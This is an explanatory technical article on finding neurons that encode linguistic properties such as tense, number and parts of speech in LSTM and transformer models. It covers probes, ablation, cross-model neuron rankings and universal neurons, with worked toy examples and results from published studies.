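# Finding and controlling neurons for linguistic properties in language models and machine translation

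## What a neuron is and what it means for one to carry a linguistic property

Neuron-level analysis of language models studies what the individual numbers inside a neural network correspond to. A language model is a network trained to predict text, usually the next word from the words before it. A neural machine translation system is a network trained to translate sentences from one language into another. Both turn every word, or piece of a word (a token), into long lists of numbers, and nobody assigns meanings to those numbers during training. Researchers have nevertheless found positions in the lists where the values are high for plural nouns or low for past-tense verbs, and have changed the tense of a translation by overwriting the values at a few positions. It is still an open question whether a property such as tense is concentrated in a handful of neurons or spread thinly over hundreds.

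*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) traces this interest to Rumelhart and McClelland, who in 1986 trained a network on the English past tense and analysed a reduced version with eight inputs and eight outputs, small enough to describe exhaustively. Around 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained networks on artificial sentences and showed that their internal states grouped words by grammatical category. Networks have long been too large to describe exhaustively, so much of the later work consists of methods for deciding which neurons to look at.

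### One sentence in two kinds of network

Take the sentence "The ministers held talks" and a translation system like those that Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, studied. One half of the system, the encoder, processes the source sentence, and the other half, the decoder, produces the translation. The encoder here is a recurrent network: it takes the words one at a time and carries a state forward from each to the next. In the most common design, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, that state consists of two vectors, a memory cell $c$ and a hidden state $h$. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give the update at word $t$ as

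$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g, \qquad h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors position by position. The network computes $f$, $i$, $o$ and $g$ afresh at each step from the current input and the previous hidden state. The first three are gates, with values between 0 and 1: $f$ sets how much of the old memory survives, $i$ how much of the new content $g$ enters, and $o$ how much of the memory passes into $h$. At "held", the third word, the top layer of Bau and colleagues' encoder produces a hidden state of 500 numbers. Each of the 500 positions is a neuron, and the number it takes at "held" is its activation for that word. At "talks" the same 500 neurons take new values, which depend on "talks" and on everything before it.

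The transformer, the architecture behind most current large language models, has no state that travels from word to word. Each token keeps its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(X), \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + g(x^{\text{mid}} W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}.$$

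The attention step takes a weighted mixture of information from "held" and the positions before it, including "ministers", and adds it to the vector at "held". This is how information about whether a subject is singular or plural can reach its verb. The second step, the feed-forward block or MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), treats each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function $g$, multiplies by a second matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, and adds the result back. The outputs of $g$ are the activations of the MLP neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, one row of $W_{\text{out}}$, and its activation sets how much of that vector the layer adds to the stream.

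The word "neuron" can mean a dimension of an LSTM state or of the residual stream, or an MLP neuron. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use it for a single output dimension of any component. By this definition, a layer of BERT base, an early transformer, has 768 neurons, and one of its attention heads has 64. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word for values after a position-by-position nonlinearity and call everything else a "unit" or "dimension". The broad usage is convenient and fits most of the literature, but it makes it easy to apply a result about one kind of vector to another kind, where it may not hold.

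### Why a result about one kind need not hold for another

A network that applies two matrices in a row computes $f(x) = xW_1W_2$. Inserting a rotation $O$ and its inverse between the matrices changes the intermediate coordinates but not the output, because $xW_1OO^{-1}W_2 = xW_1W_2$. If one coordinate encoded past tense, a 45-degree rotation can split it equally between two coordinates without changing any prediction. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate in such a network to mean anything.

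With a nonlinearity between the matrices, rotating the vector and later rotating it back can change the result. For example, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate $(1,-1)$ by 90 degrees, we get $(1,1)$, which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The coordinates now matter, and are called a privileged basis. For this reason, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched only MLP neurons. They saw no reason, apart from quirks of optimisation, for features to line up with single dimensions of the residual stream. LSTM states also have a privileged basis, because the gates and the tanh in the equations above act on each coordinate separately.

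Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the theory on a model with 200 million parameters. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the values in a residual-stream vector should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 3. They found far heavier tails, with 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer reaching extreme values. Randomly rotating the same vectors brought the kurtosis down to almost exactly 3, which suggests that features align with individual dimensions. They ruled out the rescaling step as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. Their main remaining suspect was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Models they trained with a built-in rotation had no heavy tails in the residual stream and performed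 just as well, so this alignment seems to be a by-product of training that the model does not need.

Extreme values need not have anything to do with grammar. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested that link directly in 12 language models. For each linguistic contrast, they picked the residual-stream dimension that correlated best with it on some of the data, scored that dimension on the rest, and then repeated the procedure after randomly rotating the space. The original dimensions did better than the rotated ones in all 12 models for syntax and in 11 of 12 for word endings. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.018 for syntax and 0.038 for word endings, and the best rotation they could find did much better than the original dimensions in every model. A single residual-stream dimension therefore carries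 somewhat more grammatical information than a random direction, but much less than a well-chosen one. MLP neurons look more promising. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found them as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a longer list of features with few active at once.

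Even within one LSTM, the choice of vector affects which properties the neurons appear to carry. In *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016) recorded the hidden state, the memory cell and the three gates of small language models, 64 neurons each, in more than a dozen languages. Some memory-cell neurons tracked the number of words so far, but no neuron in the hidden state or the gates tracked it strongly. The input and forget gates gave the best predictions of grammatical labels, and the memory cell gave the worst.

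### Linguistic properties and where the labels come from

A linguistic property is a labelled attribute of a word or sentence. Morphology concerns the form of words. For example, "ministers" is plural, and "held" is the past tense of "hold". Syntax concerns how words combine. In "ministers held talks", "ministers" is the subject of "held" and "talks" is its object. Semantics concerns meaning, such as whether a word names a person, a place or an event. One word usually has several labels. Sajjad and colleagues give the example "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA". Here "receives" has the suffix label "s", the part-of-speech tag for a third-person singular present verb and the tag for the start of a verb phrase. "USA" has the semantic tag for a geographical entity.

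Bau and colleagues got these labels by running spaCy, an automatic tagger, over their test sentences. Automatic tagging takes little effort and works on any text, but the tagger's mistakes become part of the data. Qian and colleagues used the Universal Dependencies treebanks, which are collections of sentences in many languages annotated to a common scheme. Their labels covered part of speech, syntactic role, gender, case, definiteness, verb form and mood. Using a treebank limits the work to the sentences and categories that its annotators covered.

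Minimal pairs don't need word labels. "The ministers hold talks" and "The ministers holds talks" differ in one respect, and only the first is grammatical. The property here is agreement, which means that a plural subject takes a plural verb. BLiMP, a widely used English collection, has 67 sets of such pairs, and de Varda and colleagues used 12 of them, each with 1,000 pairs. For word endings, they used 998 pairs built on invented words so that a model could not rely on earlier exposure to the right form. A neuron in such an experiment tracks whether the sentence is well formed rather than whether its subject is plural.

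### Probes, rankings and ablation

The standard way to connect labels with activations is a probe, a classifier trained to predict a linguistic property from a model's activations. Belinkov and Durrani (2019) describe the procedure for translation in three steps: train the translation system, use it to generate a vector for each word, and train a classifier to predict the label from the vector. In the example, the probe takes the 500 numbers for "held" and should output "past". The probe is usually simple, often a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, and its accuracy on unseen words measures how much it can recover about the property from the vector. A probe can also memorise which word takes which label, so experiments need controls for this.

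Researchers can learn little about any one neuron from a probe on all 500 numbers, so they compute a neuron ranking, which orders neurons by estimated importance, either for one property or for the whole model. They may score each neuron by its weight in a probe, by the difference between its average activations on past and present verbs, or by a measure that needs no labels.

Ablation sets chosen activations to zero, or to their average, and measures what the model loses. For translation the usual yardstick is BLEU, which compares a system's output with a reference translation. It takes the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and quadruples that also occur in the reference, averages them geometrically and lowers the score of translations that are too short. For language models it is perplexity,

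$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Perplexity and BLEU are both too coarse to show which linguistic property was affected. For example, a drop in BLEU shows that the translations got worse, but not whether the errors were in tense or vocabulary.

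### The first finds, 2015 to 2017

Karpathy and colleagues found the first single neurons to attract notice. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured each character by the value of one memory cell. One cell started high and decayed until the next line break, so its value tracked the position in the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks or brackets. One quotation cell kept its value over about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100, so the network had generalised beyond the spans it could learn from directly.

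In 2016, Shi and colleagues again found neurons that track length, this time in translation systems, as Bau and colleagues note, and Qian and colleagues found them in word-level language models. Qian and colleagues also found a hidden-state neuron that responded to something closer to grammar, activating on determiners such as "a". It still activated when they shuffled the words of the sentence, which suggests that it tracked the word itself more than its place in the structure.

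The best-known example is a unit that tracks sentiment, a semantic property. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent model with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They then fitted a sentiment classifier with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights, and one unit stood out. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. This is one of the clearest cases of localisation in the literature, but the model was trained on reviews, where sentiment affects almost every sentence.

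### Localised or distributed: four neurons and one property

Suppose a layer has four neurons and the property is plural against singular, with each covering half the words. In a localised code, one neuron averages +1 on plural words and −1 on singular ones, with random variation of standard deviation 1, and the other three are unrelated to number. In a distributed code, all four neurons carry a weaker signal, averaging +0.5 and −0.5, each with its own independent variation of the same size. In a redundant code, all four are exact copies of the informative neuron from the localised case. A probe that makes the best use of the neurons would be right this often:

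| Code | Best single neuron | All four neurons | After ablating the best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localised | 84% | 84% | 50% (chance) |
| Distributed | 69% | 84% | 81% |
| Redundant | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The middle column is identical throughout, so a probe on the whole vector cannot distinguish these networks. The first column distinguishes the distributed code from the other two, but distinguishing localised from redundant requires ablation. Real layers are more complicated because they have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and a neuron that helps with number may also respond to unrelated things. This happens under superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

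### Correlating, sufficing and being in use

"This neuron carries tense" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the neuron's activation correlates with tense. Bau and colleagues show such a neuron in an English–Arabic translation system. Its activation is positive on "recognizes" and "recalls" and negative on "published" and "held". Since "held" has no "-ed", the neuron tracks more than spelling. But it is also weakly positive on "videos" and "punishments", presumably because they end in "s" like many present-tense verbs, and "talks" in the example sentence could activate it too. A neuron may also correlate with one property because it tracks a related one. English subjects tend to come early in the sentence, so a neuron that tracked only position would correlate with being a subject.

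A stronger claim is that the neuron alone predicts the property nearly as well as the whole vector does. The sentiment unit meets this standard on film reviews. In the distributed code above, every neuron correlates with grammatical number, but no single neuron predicts it nearly as well as the whole vector.

Neither claim establishes that the model uses the neuron to produce its output. Belinkov and Glass illustrate this with a 2017 experiment by Vanmassenhove and colleagues. A classifier recovered the tense from a translation encoder's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, but the translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time, so some of the information in the encoder did not reach the output. Belinkov and Glass also cite Cífka and Bojar's comparison of translation systems, in which better BLEU scores were associated with worse probe results.

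Showing that a model uses a neuron requires changing the neuron's activation and watching the output. Radford and colleagues held the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews, and the text came out positive or negative to match, although some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences. This test can miss a neuron that the model does use. In the redundant code, ablating one neuron changes nothing because three copies remain, so a researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model didn't use it.

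## Finding neurons that recur in separately trained models

A probe can only find neurons for properties that somebody has labelled. Bau and colleagues ranked neurons without labels by training several translation systems and comparing them. They reasoned that separately trained systems learn many of the same things, so a neuron with close counterparts in other systems probably does something useful. Training starts from random weights, so neuron 12 in one system need not correspond to neuron 12 in another. The researchers therefore run the same text through every system and look for neurons in different systems whose activations rise and fall together.

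The idea of looking for neurons that recur across models came from computer vision. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and reached almost the same accuracy. For each unit in one network, they looked for the most correlated unit in another. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so some features recurred and others appeared in only one network. They also found groups of units that spanned the same subspace in several networks, although the individual units differed. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), however, reported almost no single neurons or small groups of neurons that learned similar representations.

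### Four ways to score a match

Let $x_i^m$ be the activations of neuron $i$ in model $m$ over all the words of a test text, and let $\rho$ be the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The first two rankings of Bau and colleagues compare single neurons:

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|, \qquad \text{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m' \neq m}\, \max_j |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|.$$

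MaxCorr scores each neuron by its strongest correlation with any neuron in any of the other models. MinCorr finds the neuron's strongest correlation in each of the other models and uses the lowest of these as the score. Both ignore the sign of the correlation, because a neuron with high activation on plurals and one with low activation on plurals carry the same information.

Suppose models A, B and C have two neurons each, and we want to rank the two in A. The middle columns give their correlations with the neurons in B and C.

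| Neuron | b1 | b2 | c1 | c2 | MaxCorr | MinCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| a2 | 0.05 | −0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

MaxCorr ranks a1 first because a1 has a near-copy in B. MinCorr ranks a2 first because a2 has a good match in both B and C, while no neuron in C correlates with a1 above 0.30.

The third ranking, LinReg, tries to reconstruct a neuron from all the neurons of another model at once. It fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, and ranks neurons by the error that remains over the $T$ words of the text, lowest first:

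$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(x_i^m(t) - w \cdot x^{m'}(t) - b\big)^2.$$

Regression can find a match that the first two rankings miss. If a neuron in model A equals the sum of two uncorrelated neurons in model B that have equal variance, it correlates with each at 0.71, but regression reconstructs it exactly. If it equals the sum of ten such neurons, each correlation falls to 0.32, and the regression is still exact.

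The fourth, singular vector canonical correlation analysis or SVCCA, gives up single neurons on both sides. It first reduces each model's activations to the directions that account for 99% of their variance. Writing $\tilde{x}$ for the reduced activations, it then looks for the pair of weighted sums, one from each model, that correlate best:

$$\max_{u,\,v}\; \rho\big(u \cdot \tilde{x}^m,\; v \cdot \tilde{x}^{m'}\big).$$

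It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This produces a ranking of directions, each of which can combine all the neurons in the layer.

### Eighteen translation systems

Bau and colleagues trained models on United Nations documents to translate English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. They also trained auto-encoders, which learn only to reproduce their English input. For each of the six targets, they trained three models on different sets of 500,000 sentences, 18 models in all. Every model was a two-layer LSTM, and they ranked only the 500 neurons in the encoder's top layer.

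To test a ranking, the researchers ran the encoder as usual, set the chosen neurons to zero at every word and had the decoder translate from what remained. In an English–Spanish system, zeroing the top 10% (50 neurons) as ranked by MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with only 2 to 3 points for the bottom 10%. Other language pairs showed the same pattern. Removing five of the top SVCCA directions lowered BLEU by about 15 points, roughly as much as zeroing the 50 top-ranked neurons. Much of the information the decoder uses therefore seems to lie along directions that don't coincide with single neurons.

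So the decoder relies on the highly ranked neurons, but BLEU is too coarse to show whether it relies on them for grammar, which depends on what the neurons encode.

### Position, word identity and some grammar

For each neuron, Bau and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in its activation disappears once the position of the word in the sentence is known:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(x \mid \text{position})\big]}{\text{Var}(x)}.$$

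They did the same for word identity. In the English–Spanish system, position explains 92% of the variance of neuron 464, and word identity explains 94% of the variance of neuron 260. The four rankings differ in whether they place position neurons or word-identity neurons highest. For each ranking, the table shows how many of the top ten neurons have more than half of their variance explained by position, and how many by word identity.

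| Ranking | Mostly position | Mostly word identity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinCorr | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| MaxCorr | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| LinReg | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Position is a single quantity that grows along the sentence, so an LSTM can store it in one neuron. Any two neurons that store it this way will correlate strongly, even if they come from different models. Word identity has thousands of possible values, and each word also has a part of speech, a grammatical number and a meaning. An encoder has to spread this information over many neurons, and nothing makes two encoders divide it up in the same way. A single neuron then correlates only weakly with individual neurons in another model, but a weighted sum of that model's neurons can still reproduce it. MinCorr is the strictest single-neuron score because it requires a good match in every other model, and its list is the one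 most dominated by position.

Neurons for grammar rank lower or fall in the "neither" column. One of the four MaxCorr neurons in that column, number 221, appears to be the system's best neuron for noun phrases. It classifies a word as beginning a noun phrase, inside one or outside one with 79% accuracy. The best noun-phrase neuron in each of the 15 translation systems scored between 64% and 79%. MaxCorr ranked it among about the top 50 neurons in 12 of the systems, while LinReg did so in only two.

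Neurons for text inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets are easier to tell apart from the rest. Bau and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged words that are inside these marks with the share of words inside them that the neuron flags. The best neuron reached 0.76, in an English–Chinese system where the second-best reached 0.38. One neuron stood out like this in most systems. In one French and one Arabic system, however, the best neuron scored below 0.4, barely ahead of the second, and MaxCorr ranked it below 100th. Training therefore doesn't always produce a separate neuron for even this simple property.

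The tense neuron in the English–Arabic system reached an F1 of 0.56. The best match in each French system had an absolute correlation with it of between 0.48 and 0.69. Every matched neuron in the translation systems was among its own system's five best predictors of tense. The best matches in the three auto-encoders had correlations of only 0.33, 0.19 and 0.03, presumably because a system that copies English has little need to represent tense explicitly. Bau and colleagues also suggest that the Chinese systems have weaker matches because Chinese doesn't mark tense on verbs. This explanation is less convincing, since the matches average 0.33 for Chinese and 0.38 for Spanish, which does mark tense.

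Ranking neurons without labels can also reveal ones that nobody would have thought to look for. One highly ranked neuron responds to numbers at the start of a sentence but not elsewhere. Detecting these numbers is useful to these systems because UN resolutions consist largely of numbered paragraphs, but no standard set of linguistic labels has a category for them.

### Whether the recurring neurons are simply the most active ones

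Zeroing a neuron whose activation varies widely disturbs the decoder more than zeroing one whose activation varies little, regardless of what they encode. Correlation ignores the size of the variation, but the neurons that recur across models could still be the ones that vary most. The BLEU losses would then be weak evidence about the information the models share.

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) tests whether neurons that recur across models matter more to performance. It ranks neurons by cross-model correlation, which is MaxCorr without the absolute value, using three models per task that differ in training data and starting weights. The translation encoders read the sentence in both directions and have 2,000 neurons. Zeroing the top 50 (2.5%) lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with 0.5 for the bottom 50. In LSTM language models, zeroing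 the top neurons also raised perplexity much more than zeroing the bottom ones.

They then ranked the neurons of a single model by variance and by distance from the mean. Each of these rankings shared fewer than five of its top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking, and ablating neurons in either order damaged translation less than ablating them in the cross-model order. High variance alone therefore doesn't explain the effect.

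In the same experiments, removing neurons that a classifier relied on to predict parts of speech lowered BLEU less than removing the top cross-model neurons, but more than removing the bottom ones. Among the top cross-model neurons, Dalvi and colleagues again found several that track position, as well as some for conjunctions, determiners and punctuation. These results suggest that the neurons translation depends on most overlap only partly with the best predictors of grammatical labels.

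### From LSTMs to transformers

*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) applied the same kinds of score to the mostly LSTM-based ELMo and to the transformers BERT, GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet. It used the output vectors of whole layers, which in a transformer are the residual stream. Scores that compare entire layers showed substantial similarity between architectures. The single-neuron score, which averages each neuron's correlation with its best match, was high between layers of the same model but low between models. Predicting each neuron by regression from all of another model's neurons recovered much of the similarity that the single-neuron score missed.

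These models differ in training data as well as design, which could explain some of the mismatch. The residual stream also has at most a weakly privileged basis, which gives little reason to expect its individual dimensions to match. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that small transformers trained from different seeds (the numbers that set the random starting weights) learn features whose directions match only after one model's space is rotated.

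MLP neurons, which do have a privileged basis, are a fairer test. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different seeds, using activations on 100 million tokens. With 98,304 neurons to choose from in each model, a fairly good match can arise by luck. They therefore subtracted a baseline, the best match after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of themselves. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ in model $a$ is the average of this difference over the other models $M$:

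$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{a,m} - \max_{j}\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{a,m}\Big),$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with the mixtures. They called a neuron universal if its excess exceeded 0.5.

1,253 neurons passed, about 1.3% of the total. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and the share that passes depends heavily on it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of GPT-2 small models late in training. In that comparison, 11.33% of neurons passed at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6.

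The choice between MaxCorr and MinCorr matters less here than in the toy example. For the average GPT-2 medium neuron, the correlation with its best match was only 0.049 higher in the most similar of the other four models than in the least similar. The difference is probably small because the GPT-2 models differ only in their seed, whereas Bau and colleagues' models also differ in training sentences and target language.

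Many of the neurons that recur resemble those found in the translation systems. The most common universal neurons respond to one particular word or piece of a word and are mainly in the first two layers. Some track position in the text, also in early layers, and others respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues also labelled the text with spaCy and found neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms at all depths of the network. Some grammatical neurons therefore recur in transformers, but universal neurons of all kinds make up between 1% and 5% of the total.

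Many universal neurons also have near-duplicates in their own model. For example, GPT-2 medium has 105 such neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Their weights are rarely identical, so the duplicates may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones, or they may act as an ensemble whose errors partly cancel. Either way, ablating one may have little effect, as in the redundant code described earlier.

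### Does what recurs matter more?

Matched activations show that two neurons respond to the same inputs, but not that they play the same causal role, as *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out for features of sparse autoencoders. Gurnee and colleagues found some indirect signs that universal neurons are important. These neurons tend to have large weights, which training penalises, so the weights stay large only if they improve predictions enough to offset the penalty. One neuron with large weights, in the last layer, barely favours any next token over another. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at higher values, the model's prediction became less certain, but the ranking of the candidate tokens hardly changed. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons of this kind in model families beyond GPT-2. They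 affect the output, but their role is unrelated to any linguistic property.

Nandan and colleagues tested the link directly in five GPT-2 small models at three points in training. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point were still universal at the next. Zeroing the universal neurons changed the predicted next-token probabilities substantially, while zeroing non-universal neurons changed them very little. This seems to repeat Bau and colleagues' result in a transformer, but the control is doubtful. The paper says the control zeroed all non-universal neurons, but these would be about 95% of the total, and a model that lost so many MLP neurons should fail badly. The control probably used a smaller set, whose size and layers are unclear. The layers matter because zeroing universal neurons did far more damage in the first layer than in deeper ones. The public *PolyPythias* (2025)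 models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, would allow a repeat with controls from the same layers.

Work on attention heads suggests the opposite. A head is one of several parallel parts of an attention step, each with its own weighting of earlier tokens. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times each and measured how closely each head's weightings matched those of its best counterpart in the other runs. In an eight-layer model, the average match was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. When they ablated heads one at a time, removing the heads in deeper layers that recurred least tended to raise perplexity more than removing others in the same layer. The correlations within layers were small and noisy, so this is weak evidence that unstable heads matter more, but it doesn't support the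 idea that stable heads do.

Bali and colleagues also changed the training algorithm from Adam to AdamW, which handles the penalty on large weights differently. In the deeper models, this change made heads much more consistent between runs but had little effect on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Researchers can repeat the test many more times with sparse autoencoders, because retraining them on a fixed language model takes little compute. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features recurred when they changed the seed of a large autoencoder for one MLP block of Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 and compared stable features, which recurred in at least 95%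 of runs, with unstable ones, which recurred in at most 5%. Unstable features activate less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable features still harmed GPT-2's predictions much more. Automatic descriptions of the stable features also mentioned phrases far more often (32.0% against 4.1%), while those of the unstable features more often mentioned fragments of words.

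This is the best-controlled support for the assumption, although all 96 autoencoders describe the same GPT-2 rather than separately trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together covered much the same subspace in every run, as Li and colleagues had seen with image units in 2015, but each run divided that subspace differently. A property stored this way could be present in every model without any single neuron or feature recurring, so MaxCorr and MinCorr would rank it low.

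## Ranking neurons by the weights of a trained classifier

Comparing models finds neurons that recur across them, whether or not those neurons have anything to do with grammar. To find neurons for a particular property, researchers start from labelled words. Dalvi and colleagues do this with a method they call linguistic correlation analysis. They train a probe to predict a set of labels, such as parts of speech, from all of a network's neurons at once, and then rank the neurons by the probe's weights. They need only one trained probe to rank every neuron for every label, whereas testing every subset of 2,000 neurons would be infeasible.

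### From activations to weights

Dalvi and colleagues recorded activations from the translation encoders and LSTM language models described above. Automatic taggers supplied the part-of-speech and morphological labels for 20,000 training sentences. The semantic labels, such as "location" or "month of the year", came from an annotated English collection.

The probe is a logistic regression. Let $z_i$ be the activations at word $i$ and $\theta_l$ a list of weights for label $l$, one per neuron. The weighted sum $\theta_l \cdot z_i$ is the label's score, and the probe turns the scores into probabilities:

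$$P_\theta(l \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}.$$

Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2.$$

The first term is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The other two penalise the sum of the absolute weights (the lasso or L1 penalty) and the sum of their squares (the ridge or L2 penalty). Lasso sets the weights of less useful neurons to exactly zero, while ridge shrinks weights but rarely makes them zero.

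The lasso and ridge penalties differ most when neurons are correlated. If two neurons are exact copies and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on the pair, the lasso penalty is 2 however the weight is split between them. If one neuron were even slightly more informative, it would therefore get all the weight. The ridge penalty is 4 for a split of 2 and 0 but only 2 for a split of 1 and 1, so the copies share the weight. Dalvi and colleagues use both penalties, a combination called the elastic net, because they expect some properties to be encoded in single neurons and others in groups.

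The penalty strengths $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ affect the ranking directly. On English parts of speech, the probe scored 94.0% with no penalty. Setting only $\lambda_1$ to 0.001 lowered the score to 82.8%, while setting only $\lambda_2$ to 0.001 lowered it to 93.7%. Dalvi and colleagues chose 0.00001 for both, which made the ranking sparser and lowered the score by 0.6 points.

### Merging the labels into one ranking

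Sorting by absolute weight gives a separate ranking for each label, so a single ranking for parts of speech has to merge dozens of these. The merging algorithm uses weight mass, which is a neuron's share of the total absolute weight for a label. It sets a threshold $p$, takes the top neurons for each label until their combined mass reaches $p$, and adds any new ones to the list. It then raises $p$ and repeats until every neuron is on the list.

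Here are four neurons and two labels, with each neuron's share of the mass in brackets:

| Neuron | Weight for determiner | Weight for noun |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | 1.60 (80%) | 0.5 (5%) |
| n2 | 0.20 (10%) | −4.0 (40%) |
| n3 | −0.15 (7.5%) | 3.0 (30%) |
| n4 | 0.05 (2.5%) | 2.5 (25%) |

At a threshold of 25%, n1 is enough for determiners and n2 for nouns, so these two enter the ranking first. Nouns also need n3 at 50% and n4 at 75%, so those neurons follow in that order. Sorting the neurons by their largest weight would have put n1 last, although it is by far the best neuron for determiners. The procedure also shows how concentrated each label's weight mass is. Reaching half of it takes one neuron for determiners and two for nouns.

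### Two tests of the same ranking

Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking in two ways, each time keeping only the top or bottom 10% of neurons. In the masking test, they set all other activations to zero and applied the probe they had already trained. In the retraining test, they trained a new probe on the kept neurons alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Labels and model | All neurons | Top 10%, masked | Top 10%, retrained | Bottom 10%, masked | Bottom 10%, retrained |
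|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech, translation | 93.5 | 69.8 | 89.1 | 15.8 | 80.6 |
| English semantic tags, translation | 90.1 | 51.5 | 85.6 | 16.3 | 73.4 |
| German morphology, translation | 87.3 | 21.8 | 79.3 | 15.7 | 75.4 |
| English part of speech, language model | 92.9 | 54.2 | 85.8 | 18.4 | 62.4 |

Masking does so much damage because training fitted the original probe's weights together. Suppose a kept neuron adds an average of 2 to each word's noun score, and the other neurons subtract an average of 2. Setting the others to zero leaves noun scores 2 too high on average, so the probe labels many verbs as nouns, even though the kept neuron separates the two as well as before. A new probe can correct this offset.

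Retraining also reveals information that the original probe made little use of. A neuron with a low weight adds little once the others are available, but it may still carry a lot of information by itself. In the masking test, the bottom 200 neurons of the translation encoder give an accuracy of 15.8%, close to the 14.3% that the probe scored when the penalties were strong enough to wipe out its weights. A new probe trained on the same 200 neurons labels four words in five correctly. Information that helps to predict parts of speech must therefore be spread well beyond the top neurons, though not evenly, since a new probe scores 8.5 points higher on the top 200.

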